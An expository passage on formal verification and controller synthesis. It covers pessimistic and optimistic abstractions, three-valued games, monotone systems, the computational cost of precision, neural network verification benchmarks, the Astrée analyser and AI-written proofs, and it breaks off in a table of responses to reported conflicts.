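Suppose the tank starts at level 4, and the policy fills at levels 1 to 4 and drains at levels 5 to 8. The invariant "the level is 4 or 5" meets all three conditions. "The level is 4" fails the second, because filling leads to 5. "The level is at most 5" fails the third, because it includes an empty tank. A solver can check these conditions for any proposed invariant, so a bad guess from a language model cannot cause a false proof.

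In the ICE framework, a learner proposes invariants and a checker returns counterexamples. A counterexample is a state the invariant must include, a state it must exclude, or a pair of states where including the first requires including the second. For the proposed invariant "the level is 4", the checker would return the pair 4 and 5. *LimICE* (2026) adds a language model to this framework. *Compositional Loop Invariant Inference for Multiphase Programs via Structured Neurosymbolic Reasoning* (2026) addresses loops with several phases, such as one that fills a tank and then drains it. An invariant for such a loop often needs a separate part for each phase.

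*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) applies a similar exchange to formal languages, which are precisely defined sets of strings. A language model proposes a definition, and a program called the teacher compares it with the correct one. If they differ, the teacher returns strings that the proposal wrongly includes or leaves out, and the model tries again. The teacher can also return a pattern that covers many such strings, so the model can correct them together. The check is reliable because the teacher has an exact definition of the target, which verifiers of physical systems rarely have.

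Invariants can also help in a search for a policy. For example, one state made Brorholt and colleagues' shield too strict for the bouncing ball. An invariant that ruled out that state would justify ignoring it.

However, proofs about existing programs do not carry over directly to the search for a policy. As Heim and Dimitrova point out, a termination argument for a program describes what that program does. In a game, the argument must also show that some policy can force the outcome against every move of the environment. A language model would have to propose both the policy and the argument, and the checker would have to test them.

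## Proving that a conflict is real

A search for a policy may fail because no policy exists, but a pessimistic model cannot prove this by itself. No matter how precise the model is, the failure may depend on a move that the real environment cannot make. The CEGAR loop avoids this problem by replaying the environment's plan on the detailed system. Another solution is to build a second model that errs in the policy's favour.

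### An optimistic model

An optimistic model contains every move the policy might have and only those moves of the environment that can certainly happen. Write P for the pessimistic model, S for the real system and O for the optimistic model. Then

some policy works in P ⟹ some policy works in S ⟹ some policy works in O

If no policy works in O, none works in S, and the conflict is real.

For the water tower, an optimistic model could consist of days that have occurred. Suppose the supplier's records include a day on which consumers drew 7,500 litres. The stations and the tank could have supplied at most 7,327 litres, so no policy could have kept the firefighting reserve on that day. If such a day can happen again, the conflict is real, whatever else consumers might do.

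This kind of proof shows a real conflict only if the model includes everything the policy could do. If an operator can open a link to a neighbouring town's supply and the model omits it, the conclusion that no policy can meet all the requirements may be false.

The full-information test and the optimistic calculation for a family of two models, both described earlier, work in the same way.

When states are grouped, the two models differ in who decides which real state of a group the system is in. In the pessimistic model the environment decides, and in the optimistic model the policy does. Together they give one of three verdicts:

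| Pessimistic model | Optimistic model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some policy works | Some policy works | Feasible |
| No policy works | No policy works | Infeasible |
| No policy works | Some policy works | Undecided |

When the tank's levels 1 to 8 form a single group, no policy works in the pessimistic model, as before. In the optimistic model, the policy fills and places the tank at level 3, so the tank stays within its limits forever. The verdict is therefore "undecided". Splitting the group into 1–4 and 5–8 changes the verdict to "feasible".

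If the allowed band shrinks to level 4 alone, filling leads to 5 and draining to 3, both outside the band. The group of allowed levels then contains a single real level, so neither side has a choice to make, and no policy works in either model. The verdict is "infeasible" without refinement. Each requirement can still be met alone, by always filling or always draining. To meet both, the engineer has to widen the band or install a pump that moves less water at each step.

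Splitting a group reduces the environment's choices in the pessimistic model and the policy's choices in the optimistic one, so a case decided using the two models stays decided after further splits.

### Three-valued games

Computer scientists call this approach three-valued abstraction. De Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan (2004) point out in *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* that an ordinary conservative abstraction works for only one of the two players when used to prove that a player has a winning strategy. Their three-valued games work for either player.

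De Alfaro and Roy (2007), in *Solving Games Via Three-Valued Abstraction Refinement*, turned the idea into an algorithm, which Neis (2008) explains in a seminar paper of the same title. The algorithm sorts the groups into three classes. From a must-win group, the policy can win whatever real state the system is in. From a never-win group, it cannot win from any real state. The remaining groups are undecided. For a requirement to stay within limits, the algorithm works as follows:

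1. To find the must-win groups, start with all groups that lie wholly within the limits. Remove any group containing a real state from which the policy cannot stay in the remaining groups, and repeat until nothing changes.
2. To find the never-win groups, do the same but remove a group only if the policy cannot stay in the remaining groups from any of its real states. The groups removed are never-win.
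3. If the starting group is must-win, answer yes. If it is never-win, answer no.
4. Otherwise, take an undecided group that borders on the never-win region. Separate the real states from which the environment can force the system into that region, and return to step 1.

Suppose the tank's band is levels 4 and 5, and the pump always runs for two steps at a time. The first model has three groups within the band, "ready", "one more fill to come" and "one more drain to come", each covering both levels. All three are undecided. For example, with one more fill to come, a tank at level 4 rises safely to 5, but a tank at level 5 rises to 6, outside the band.

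The algorithm splits the two groups that have a step still to come, so "level 5 with one more fill to come" and "level 4 with one more drain to come" become never-win groups. A tank that is ready at level 4 can only fill into the first of these groups or drain straight out of the band. A tank that is ready at level 5 can only drain into the second or fill straight out of the band. The "ready" group is therefore never-win as well, which proves after two splits that the conflict is real.

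According to Neis, the three-valued algorithm never needs a finer model than the counterexample-guided method, and sometimes a coarser one is enough. It checks whether each real state in a group has some good move. The counterexample-guided method saves memory by recording only steps between pairs of groups, which loses precision. On the original tank, the three-valued algorithm's check succeeds without splitting any groups, because every level from 1 to 8 has an action that keeps the tank within its limits. The resulting policy does have to read the exact level.

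Walker and Ryzhyk's *Predicate Abstraction for Reactive Synthesis* uses the algorithm to write device drivers, the programs through which a computer operates its hardware. In its teaching example, a driver must get a requested number into a device's memory. The driver can write a number to a register, and the device then copies the register into memory. The register, the memory and the request each hold 32 bits, and a flag shows whether the device is busy, so the game has 2⁹⁷ states.

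The algorithm can start by grouping states by two conditions, whether the device is busy and whether the memory holds the requested number. The group where the device is busy and the memory holds the wrong number is then undecided, because the outcome depends on what is in the register. The algorithm splits that group by whether the register holds the requested number. The driver can make this third condition true by writing the requested number, so the driver wins from every state. With three conditions, the algorithm has needed at most eight groups.

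For real devices, even working out which moves exist in each group can take too long. Walker and Ryzhyk therefore start with crude guesses, allowing the policy every move in every group in the optimistic calculation and none in the pessimistic one. The program corrects these guesses only on the border between must-win and undecided groups, and splits a group only when corrections no longer help. Their drivers required models with up to 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) abstract states.

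Optimistic and pessimistic bounds are also useful outside games. For example, a designer may require that a machine can always return to its starting state. An over-approximation might contain a way back that the real machine lacks, so checking only the over-approximation could lead to approving a machine that fails the requirement. Onderka (2024) verifies requirements of this kind with a three-valued method in *Input-based Framework for Three-valued Abstraction Refinement*. In *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies*, Finkbeiner, Metzger and colleagues (2025) design controllers for many machines at once. For each output, they bound the set of machines on which it is correct from above and below.

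Like the CEGAR loop, the three-valued algorithm always finishes on finite systems but may run forever on games with unbounded whole numbers.

### Conflicts over whole numbers

The tool that found a policy for the elevator with no top floor had trouble with problems for which no policy exists. *sweap* (Azzopardi, Di Stefano and Piterman, 2026) describes a new version that addresses this by giving the policy more power.

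In their example, a game has two stages and a whole number x, which we can take to start at 0. In stage one, the policy can raise or lower x by one at each step, for any number of steps, and may move to stage two whenever x is not negative. In stage two, the environment adds any whole number it chooses at every step. The policy must eventually reach stage two, and x must always stay below 10. The policy can easily meet either requirement alone, but it cannot guarantee both because the environment can add 10 as soon as stage two begins.

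The ordinary method never detects this. In its model, the environment must specify at every step which conditions hold, such as "x is negative". Suppose the policy lowers x many times and then begins to raise it. To specify correctly when x stops being negative, the environment has to count the steps, and a finite plan can count only up to some limit. Beyond that limit, the plan specifies a false condition and the replay rejects it. The tool adds another condition, and the same failure occurs at a slightly higher limit.

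The new version can swap the roles, so that the policy announces the conditions on x while the environment still chooses the numbers to add. The policy can now give false answers whenever the model's conditions are too coarse to expose them, which makes the model optimistic. The environment still wins by waiting for stage two and adding 10. Since the policy loses even with this advantage, the conflict is real.

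Azzopardi and colleagues run the tool both with and without swapping the roles and take whichever result comes first. They tested it on 95 problems, 23 of which have no policy, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. It solved 84, including 22 of the 23 with no policy, and solved 12 of them only by swapping the roles. A configuration close to the older prototype solved 65. The robot-repair problem, on which the earlier search never ended, now takes under seven seconds.

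They also compared it with Issy, the only other available tool that handles such problems in the same formats. On 66 infeasible problems, sweap solved 58 and Issy 50, although some of the problems appear in more than one format. Issy's task was easier because it reports only that no policy exists, whereas sweap also produces the environment's winning plan. The general problem is undecidable, so no such tool can prove every real conflict.

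### Systems with a worst direction

For machines with continuous states, an optimistic model can be as hard to build as a pessimistic one. Saoud, Makdesi and colleagues (2026), in *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems*, build both cheaply for monotone systems, in which a larger state, input or disturbance never leads to a smaller next state:

x₁ ≤ x₂, u₁ ≤ u₂ and d₁ ≤ d₂ ⟹ f(x₁, u₁, d₁) ≤ f(x₂, u₂, d₂)

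Here x is the state, u the input, d the disturbance and f the rule that gives the next state. One state counts as larger than another only if it is at least as large in every component. The designer may choose which direction counts as larger for each component. For a car following another car, a larger state can mean a shorter gap and a higher speed, and so more danger. If a car starts closer to its leader and faster than another car does, brakes less and follows a slower leader, it will still be closer and faster at the next step. Models of traffic flow, small power grids and some biological processes also have this property.

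The requirements must also be lower-closed, which Saoud and colleagues define to mean that if one run meets a requirement, every run that is lower at each moment also meets it. "Keep the gap above zero" and "stay below 15 metres per second" are both lower-closed in the car's ordering.

Because danger increases as the gap shrinks or the speed grows, each model can use a single corner of a grid cell to represent the whole cell. Suppose a cell covers gaps from 7 to 10.5 metres and speeds from 5 to 6 metres per second. The pessimistic model treats every car in the cell as if it were 7 metres behind the leader and travelling at 6 metres per second. The optimistic model uses 10.5 metres and 5 metres per second. Both assume the worst leader, one that stands still. After half a second, the gap is about 4 metres in the pessimistic model and 8 in the optimistic one. In this example, each model therefore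 needs only one step for each cell and input, while the box method described earlier might need dozens.

The main theorem is that any controller for the pessimistic model can be converted into one for the real system, and that if the optimistic model has no controller, the real system has none either. The second part holds even though the optimistic model uses a finite list of inputs, because the list includes the lowest input and rounding an input down can only help the policy.

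A second theorem shows how fine the grid must be. Let ηⱼ be the largest width of a cell along component j, and αᵢⱼ the most that component i of the next state can change per unit of component j. The difference between the two models corresponds to an extra disturbance of at most εᵢ in component i, provided that

εᵢ ≥ αᵢ₁η₁ + αᵢ₂η₂ + … + αᵢₙηₙ

together with a shift of up to one cell width in the requirement. For the car, Saoud and colleagues use factors of 1 and 1 for the gap and 0 and 1 for the speed. With cells 0.25 wide in both directions, the disturbance is 0.5 metres in the gap and 0.25 metres per second in the speed.

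The test case was a car of 1,370 kilograms that must keep its speed between 0 and 15 metres per second and never touch the car ahead, which may travel at any speed in the same range. The exact set of safe starting states can be calculated in this case. On a grid of 20 by 14 cells, the pessimistic model certified a clearly smaller set as safe, and the set that the optimistic model could not rule out was clearly larger. On a grid of 280 by 60 cells, the set certified by the pessimistic model was almost the same as the exact one.

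The method also works without equations. If a sampled run started from a state and input at least as dangerous as the ones in question, its next state is an upper limit on the danger. Less dangerous samples give a lower limit. With 10,000 samples of the car, the models built from data enclosed those built from equations on both sides, as the theory predicts. A designer could therefore use measurements to prove that no controller exists, but must already know that the system is monotone.

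In a monotone system, lower-closed requirements never conflict with one another. Always choosing the lowest input gives a run at least as low as any other policy's run under the same disturbances, so if any policy meets a given requirement, this one does too. For the car, this policy means braking as hard as possible forever. A joint specification is therefore infeasible only if one of its requirements is infeasible alone. The models are still useful because they show how hard the car may accelerate in each state, and from which states even full braking comes too late.

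The tank is monotone, since more water now means more water later, but "do not overflow" is lower-closed while "do not run dry" is upper-closed. Saoud and colleagues say that similar results hold when all the requirements are upper-closed, but keeping the level within a band combines the two types. When the band is level 4 alone, each limit passes its own test, and the method does not detect the conflict. A car that also had to stay above a minimum speed would have the same problem.

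### When a "no" applies to a slightly disturbed system

An older approach covers a much wider class of systems but gives a weaker "no". Liu (2018), in *Robust Abstractions for Control Synthesis*, considers systems of the form

x(next) = f(x, u) + w

where w is a disturbance of size at most δ. The function f need not be monotone, and the requirements may point in any direction. It is enough that the state and input stay within bounded ranges and that f does not change arbitrarily fast.

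Choose any two sizes δ₁ < δ₂. Liu proves that a finite model exists that is more pessimistic than the system with disturbances up to δ₁ and less pessimistic than the system with disturbances up to δ₂. The grid is fine enough if

δ₁ + L(η + μ) + η + ε ≤ δ₂

where η is the width of a cell, μ the spacing between inputs, ε the error in calculating each step and L a limit on how fast f changes. Searching this model yields either a controller that withstands disturbances up to δ₁ or a proof that no controller withstands disturbances up to δ₂. The proof also assumes slightly stricter requirements, with a small safety margin that the designer can choose.

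If δ₁ is 0, the smaller disturbance vanishes and the first answer concerns the system as the designer described it. A "no" then means that any policy that works in this system either fails under some sequence of disturbances no larger than δ₂ or comes closer to a limit than the margin allows. The system may have no safe policy, or it may have one that tolerates almost no error.

A simple system shows the difference. Let x(next) = 2x + u, where u lies between −1 and 1 and x must stay in the same range. If x starts at exactly 1, the input −1 holds it there forever, so a safe policy exists. But any outward disturbance, however small, pushes x over the limit, and no input can bring it back. The procedure can therefore return "no" at every precision, although the requirement is feasible. If x starts at 0.9, the system can withstand disturbances of up to 0.1, so with δ₂ at 0.05 and a small enough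 margin, the procedure is certain to find a policy.

Saoud and colleagues object to Liu's earlier work because the original system may have a controller even when the disturbed system has none. Their own pessimistic model has the same weakness when used alone. Finding no controller for it rules out only controllers that withstand the extra disturbance ε and meet a requirement tightened by one cell width. They need the optimistic model to rule out all other controllers.

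If real disturbances can take any value up to δ₂ at every step, the disturbed system is no harsher than the real one, so the "no" also applies to the real machine, apart from the margin. If real disturbances are much smaller than δ₂, the designer can reduce δ₂ and search again, but this requires a finer grid.

Liu's example is a vehicle that must steer around three obstacles to reach a goal. A controller designed for disturbances up to 0.05 failed in a simulation with disturbances up to 0.15. This shows that one controller fails at 0.15, but to show that every controller does, Liu would have to set δ₂ to 0.15 and get a "no". *Robustly Complete Finite-State Abstractions for Control Synthesis of Stochastic Systems* (Meng and Liu, 2023) extends the approach to systems with random noise and requirements on probabilities, where completeness is again approximate.

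## What precision costs

Refining a model removes false conflicts, but a finer model has more states for the computer to build, store and search.

### How fast grids grow

A grid with 100 cells along each axis has 10,000 cells for a system with two variables and a million for one with three. A drone has a position and a speed in each of three directions, so it has six variables and its grid has 10¹² cells. Storing one byte per cell would take a terabyte, and a useful model also has to list the steps that lead out of each cell.

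The same growth makes refinement computationally demanding. In Saoud and colleagues' formula for monotone systems, the gap between the pessimistic and optimistic models shrinks in proportion to the width of the cells. Making the gap ten times smaller therefore means making the cells ten times narrower along every axis, which takes 100 times as many cells for the two-variable car and a million times as many for a six-variable drone.

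Searching the finished model takes comparatively little computation if the requirements only forbid things. A program that marks unsafe cells, like Brorholt and colleagues', can finish in time roughly proportional to the number of steps in the model. Adding more such requirements does not enlarge the grid, because a policy meets them all by staying in the region where every one holds.

A model needs more states when a requirement depends on the past. The HYDAC pump may not switch twice within two seconds, so each state of its model has to include the time since the last switch. Every yes-or-no fact about the past can double the number of states, so ten requirements that each need one such fact can multiply it by 1,024. Designers who combine many requirements may therefore choose coarser cells when the margin between the requirements is narrowest.

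### The worst case in theory

Engineers often write requirements in linear temporal logic (LTL), the language of "always" and "eventually" mentioned earlier. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner established around 1990 that deciding whether any policy meets an LTL specification is 2EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm exists, but its worst-case running time grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, where n reflects the length of the specification, and no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth. Adding one to n squares this figure, which is about 4 billion for n = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁹ for n = 6.

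The question is undecidable if the system contains whole numbers with no upper limit. A program with two unlimited counters can imitate any computer, so a method that settled every such game would also settle whether any given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that.

ReLU units in a neural network pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Deciding whether a network built from these units can break a requirement on its output is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but no known algorithm quickly finds one, or rules one out, in every case.

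The first two results are proved outright. NP-completeness leaves open whether a fast algorithm exists, because nobody has settled whether P equals NP. Researchers who wanted a firmer claim used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is now known to be false. It held that 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes time exponential in n. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The supposed exponential difficulty of 3-SAT therefore can't be used to argue that exact verification must take exponential time.

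The new algorithm does not by itself make verification fast, since a result about very large n may bring no gain on problems of practical size. Worst-case running times are also a poor guide to typical ones, as Seshia's example of routine circuit checking shows. Only measurement can show how much computing time precision takes in practice.

### Measuring the trade on small machines

Peper and colleagues measured false alarms on three small systems, each with a controller already in place. For every cell of a grid, the verifier tries to prove that all runs starting there meet the requirement. They separately estimated which cells are truly safe, using a dense calculation on a uniform grid, and then worked out what share of those cells the verifier had proved safe. A share of 1 would mean no false alarms. These experiments test checking a fixed controller rather than searching for one, but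 the extra steps in the model that cause a false alarm here would also count against every policy in a search.

In the first system, a point described by two variables spirals towards a fixed point and must come within 2 units of it. In the second, a neural network trained over 5,000 attempts steers a small car that must climb out of a valley. In the third, a unicycle moves at constant speed and must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the area. Its state has three variables, two for position and one for heading.

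Peper and colleagues compared three ways of finding the steps between cells: upright boxes, slanted shapes called polytopes, and random sampling. The table gives the share of truly safe cells that the verifier proved safe and the time needed to build the model.

| System and grid | Boxes | Polytopes | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiralling point, 100 × 100 | 0.931 in 0.1 s | 0.941 in 1.0 s | 0.942 in 0.8 s |
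| Car in a valley, 100 × 100 | 0.836 in 0.2 s | 0.891 in 2.5 s | 0.900 in 2.2 s |
| Unicycle, 60 × 60 × 60 | 0.217 in 9 s | 0.220 in 162 s | 0.271 in 43 s |

Polytopes removed about a third of the false alarms for the car. For the unicycle, they took about 18 times as long as boxes and raised the share of safe cells proved by 0.003. Even the best method left more than 70 per cent of the unicycle's safe cells unproved, although the problem has only three variables.

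Sampling has the highest figures because it never adds a step that the system cannot take. It can miss real steps, though, so its guarantee is only statistical. Peper and colleagues kept drawing random states until this quantity fell below 0.01:

c₁/N + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/N)

Here N is the number of samples, c₁ is the number of steps seen exactly once, and δ is the accepted chance of error, set to 0.01. The unicycle needed 19.3 million samples to give 99 per cent confidence that a randomly chosen state has less than a 1 per cent chance of taking a step missing from the model.

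One per cent of the unicycle's state space is as large as 2,160 cells, and the missing steps could include some that lead into the obstacle. A tighter guarantee requires many more samples, because the second term shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Reducing the limit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would take at least 119 million.

In a second experiment, Peper and colleagues removed self-loops, the steps that let the environment in the model hold the system in one cell forever. One method calculated which states could still be in the cell after each step and deleted the self-loop if none remained. The other simulated 469 random starts and deleted the self-loop if every run left the cell within 50 steps, which gives 99 per cent confidence that at least 99 per cent of runs leave. The two methods raised the shares by the same amounts.

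For the unicycle, the polytope figure rose from 0.195 to 0.401 and the sampling figure from 0.240 to 0.630, but the box figure rose only from 0.192 to 0.196. The starting figures were lower than in the first experiment, and the models took about five times as long to build, so the results of the two experiments do not form a single series.

The gains came from very few cells. About 0.5 per cent of the cells in the polytope model had a self-loop, and about 0.1 per cent in the sampled model. Since the unicycle must eventually reach its goal, the verifier has to reject every cell from which a run might enter a self-loop and stay there forever. The box model probably gained so little because its other extra steps still led to the obstacle or out of the area.

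The third experiment tried the CEGAR loop, which splits cells only where needed to rule out a spurious counterexample. For the car, it started with 20 cells along each axis. With boxes, the share of safe cells proved safe rose from 0.081 to 0.430 in 77 minutes, and the model grew to about 6,500 cells. The plain grid of 10,000 cells reached 0.836 in a fifth of a second.

For the unicycle, also starting from 20 cells along each axis, the loop did not help. The share of cells proved stayed at about 0.09 with polytopes after 89 minutes, and fell from 0.094 to 0.045 with boxes after 34 minutes. Peper and colleagues attribute this to self-loops, which keep producing new counterexamples that splitting does not easily remove. The fall may also come from counting cells instead of area, because splitting an unproved cell into several lowers the share even if the verifier still proves everything it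 proved before.

With two variables, a designer can use a fine grid everywhere and gains little from choosing where to refine, so these figures do not show that CEGAR is a poor method in general. The Fujitsu chip had up to 2⁵⁰⁰ states, too many for any uniform grid to cover. For machines like the unicycle, the figures suggest removing self-loops first and refining afterwards.

### Neural networks

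The developers of a neural network know its parameters exactly, so a false alarm about the network itself comes entirely from the verifier's method. This makes networks a clean test of how much extra computation a more precise method needs.

Most verifiers replace each ReLU unit with a convex relaxation, a simpler region that contains every input-output pair of the unit. If the input x lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, the usual relaxation allows any output y that satisfies

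y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

These three lines form a triangle around the unit's bent graph. Linear bounds are easy to pass from layer to layer, so the verifier can quickly bound the output of a large network.

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 0.5)

The output is zero for negative x, rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to zero at x = 1. Suppose the output must never exceed 0.6. The relaxation lets the first unit produce as much as (x + 1)/2, which is 0.75 at x = 0.5, where the second unit still contributes nothing. The verifier therefore gets an upper bound of 0.75 and cannot prove that the network meets the requirement, although it does.

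The triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the unit's graph, so no convex method that treats units one at a time can get below 0.75 here. Methods that add constraints linking several units can do better, but each constraint adds computing time.

Branch and bound removes the rest of the error by splitting cases. If x is negative, the first unit outputs exactly zero, so the network's output is at most zero. If x is positive, the first unit outputs exactly x, and the bound falls to 0.5. One split therefore proves the requirement. In a larger network, k units that may each be on either side of their bend give up to 2ᵏ cases, which is more than a quadrillion for 50 units. Good tools avoid most of these cases by splitting the units that matter most and dropping a branch as soon as its bound is good enough.

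*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combined fast linear bounds, computed on graphics processors, with branch and bound. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, looked for counterexamples and calculated linear bounds but never split cases. It proved only 544 requirements. The lack of splitting only partly explains this low total, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor and had results for only 17 of the 24 sets of problems.

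Exact verification still fails in some cases. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers to resist small changes to their input and tested each on 10,000 images. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per image to decide whether slightly changing the pixels could change the label. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 questions, and those unanswered questions took about 35 days of computing.

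For two of the networks, the time-outs were numerous enough to hide which one was better:

| Network | Proved correct and robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.0 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Wide | 60.3 per cent | 14.3 per cent |

The standard network looks more robust, but if all the undecided images were robust, the wide network would lead by 74.6 to 72.6 per cent. A designer who required 70 per cent of images to pass would reject both networks, and either rejection might be a mistake.

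Tighter bounds take longer to compute, so they do not always save time. Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on lsnc VNN-COMP*, a leaderboard page, compares α,β-CROWN with a version that tightens its bounds at every split. On problems about the stability of neural-network controllers, the tighter version needed one twenty-seventh as many cases. Each case took about 20 times as long, so the total time fell from 115 to 84 seconds. On networks that stand in for parts of computer systems, the tighter version halved the number of cases but took almost four times as long on each, so the total rose from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, according to Wizwand's *Neural Network Verification on nn4sys VNN-COMP*. Of the four methods that verified 194 requirements here, the fastest was a variant with looser bounds that take less time to compute, at 1,166 seconds. Other tools finished sooner but verified at most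 53 requirements.

Rounding also causes trouble at this level of precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that a requirement that holds under the exact limits may fail under slightly wider ones. One tool could therefore prove a requirement while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers would count as correct. From 2026, counterexamples must satisfy the input limits exactly.

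Most of these problems are also local, meaning they concern small changes to one image or one set of readings. The problem set closest to control engineering involves checking whether a safety certificate, similar to a barrier function, is valid throughout a system's state space. Its networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs, while the largest image network in the competition has 138 million parameters.

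### Removing false alarms from flight software

The same problem arose in ordinary software two decades earlier. In 2001 a team led by Patrick Cousot in Paris began developing Astrée, an analyser for control programs written in C. It looks for errors such as division by zero, numbers too large to store and reads beyond the end of an array. Astrée is sound, so it raises an alarm wherever it cannot rule out an error. On a large flight-control program, an early version raised more than a thousand false alarms. Engineers would have had to investigate each one by hand to tell whether it was a real error.

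Many of the alarms had a specific cause that a general increase in precision would not have removed. Flight software is full of filters that smooth sensor readings, for example

x(next) = 1.5x − 0.7x(previous) + w

where the reading w lies between −1 and 1 and x starts at zero. The value of x never goes beyond 10 in either direction. An analyser that keeps only a range for each variable finds limits of 1, 2.5, 5.45 and 10.9 after the first four steps, and the limits then nearly double at every step until the number seems too large to store. The range leaves out the fact that a large x usually follows a large previous x with the same sign, so the second term pulls it back.

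Cousot's team added a type of fact designed for such filters. If the current x is plotted against the previous x, a suitable ellipse contains every point the filter can reach. If the analyser tracks this ellipse, its limits on x stay finite and the alarm disappears. The team also added facts for other common patterns, such as limits on the sum or difference of two variables. A program with 10,000 variables has about 50 million pairs, so Astrée tracks these limits only within small groups of related variables.

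The additions cut the false alarms to about a dozen, and further work removed the rest. In November 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, 132,000 lines of C, was free of the errors it looks for. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary PC and raised no false alarms. It needed so little computing because experts had spent about two years finding the right facts for one family of programs. An analyser tuned this way may raise many false alarms on software of a different kind. *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving* (Vojdani, 2026) still lists false positives as the weakness of sound analysis.

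### What AI makes cheaper

Much of that expert effort went into proposing facts that a program could check. Language models can do similar work. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that writing proofs is one of their best uses, because a small, trustworthy program rejects every invalid proof and the model can try again.

Progress since then has been fast. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, 2025) tested models on writing code together with a proof that it meets a formal specification. The models solved 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, which has a lot of proof automation, but only 27 per cent in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) described a complete Lean proof of the theorem, whose first published proof ran to 129 pages. Claude, the company's language model, wrote 13 million lines in 11 days, largely on its own.

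The clearest evidence about software comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), on joint work with the company Theorem. The project covered 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that looks for crashes by feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs. Claude turned the tests into proofs and found bugs that the tests had missed for years. For comparison, experts had taken 20 person-years to verify the core of one small operating system, seL4. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 1.5 million per library.

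EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of the 239 test programs finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The proofs do not cover larger inputs or any part of a library that the tests do not use. They also rely on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof for a program on x86 processors, which are far more common but harder to model. That project combined AI models with expert guidance.

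The limit on input size is less of a problem than it may seem, because a company can enforce it by refusing larger files before they reach the library. The analysis can then safely assume that inputs stay within the limit.

AI is also starting to be used to write verifiers. Second place in the 2026 neural network competition went to vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built in two months with Anthropic's coding tool. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers marked none of its answers as wrong. They marked answers from eight other tools, including one answer from the winner, as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample, so a sound method does not guarantee a sound program. Ladner and colleagues suggest a longer-term goal of having tools output a proof whenever they find that no counterexample exists. A simple checker could then confirm the result, whether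 a person or an AI wrote the tool.

When proofs take little effort to write, it should be easier to remove conflicts that the verifier's method creates. An AI model that can write a million lines of proof about one program can work with its exact behaviour instead of grouping states together. But the evidence from the 123 libraries is about checking finished programs for crashes, not finding a policy that satisfies several competing requirements. AI also doesn't make the worst cases any easier, since the results on LTL specifications and unlimited whole numbers apply to every algorithm.

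### Facts that no computation supplies

A proof checker, Kleppmann's safeguard against invented proofs, rejects invalid steps but does not check whether the assumptions are true. Suppose someone adds an assumption to the water tower model that the town never draws more than 7,000 litres a day. The tower can deliver 7,327, so the apparent conflict disappears, and a computer can check the resulting proof of safety line by line. But if the town draws 7,500 litres in a heatwave, the firefighting reserve runs out despite the proof.

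Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to writing the specification, building the model and choosing its assumptions. Their company sells this expertise, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the examples in the 123 libraries fit it. Proofs on that scale were possible partly because the system being verified is fully written down. The compiled program is a file, and the processor's published manual defines what each instruction does.

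The internals of neural networks are equally well documented. For a physical machine, engineers have to measure friction, delays and motor strength, and the measurements have errors. People are even harder to describe, and a verifier with unlimited computing power would still report any conflict caused by uncertainty about their behavior.

Faster computers do not make new data easier to collect. To halve the error in an estimated average, a researcher needs four times as many independent observations. Some data also take time to collect, however much anyone spends. The Danish supplier's 88 days of demand readings cannot show what happens in a drought that comes once in ten years, and the only sure way to record that is to wait for one.

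## When a requirement is weakened to remove a conflict that was not real

If a finer model would take too long to compute and better data would take years to collect, engineers can still make verification succeed by weakening a requirement. *Weakening Goals in Logical Specifications* (Andrew, 2025) defines a weakening of a requirement as one that permits every behaviour the original permits, and possibly more. A weaker requirement may be the best anyone can get when the conflict is real, but when the conflict exists only in the model, weakening gives up protection that the system could have provided.

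### What each response does to the guarantee

A verified policy π comes with a guarantee of this form:

∀m ∈ U: m(π) ⊨ (A ⟹ Φ)

In words, the policy meets every requirement in every candidate model in the uncertainty set U, as long as the assumptions A about the environment hold. Designers who face a reported conflict have seven main options:

| Response | Example | Effect on the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
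| Refine the model | Split the tank's levels into 1–4 and 5–8 | Keeps it |
| Gather evidence | Test the patient's blood before choosing a dose | Keeps it, as far as the test is reliable |
| Let the policy use more information | Set the pumps every 15 minutes instead of once at midnight | Keeps it |
| Repair the policy | Change the action in the few situations that lead to danger | Keeps it |
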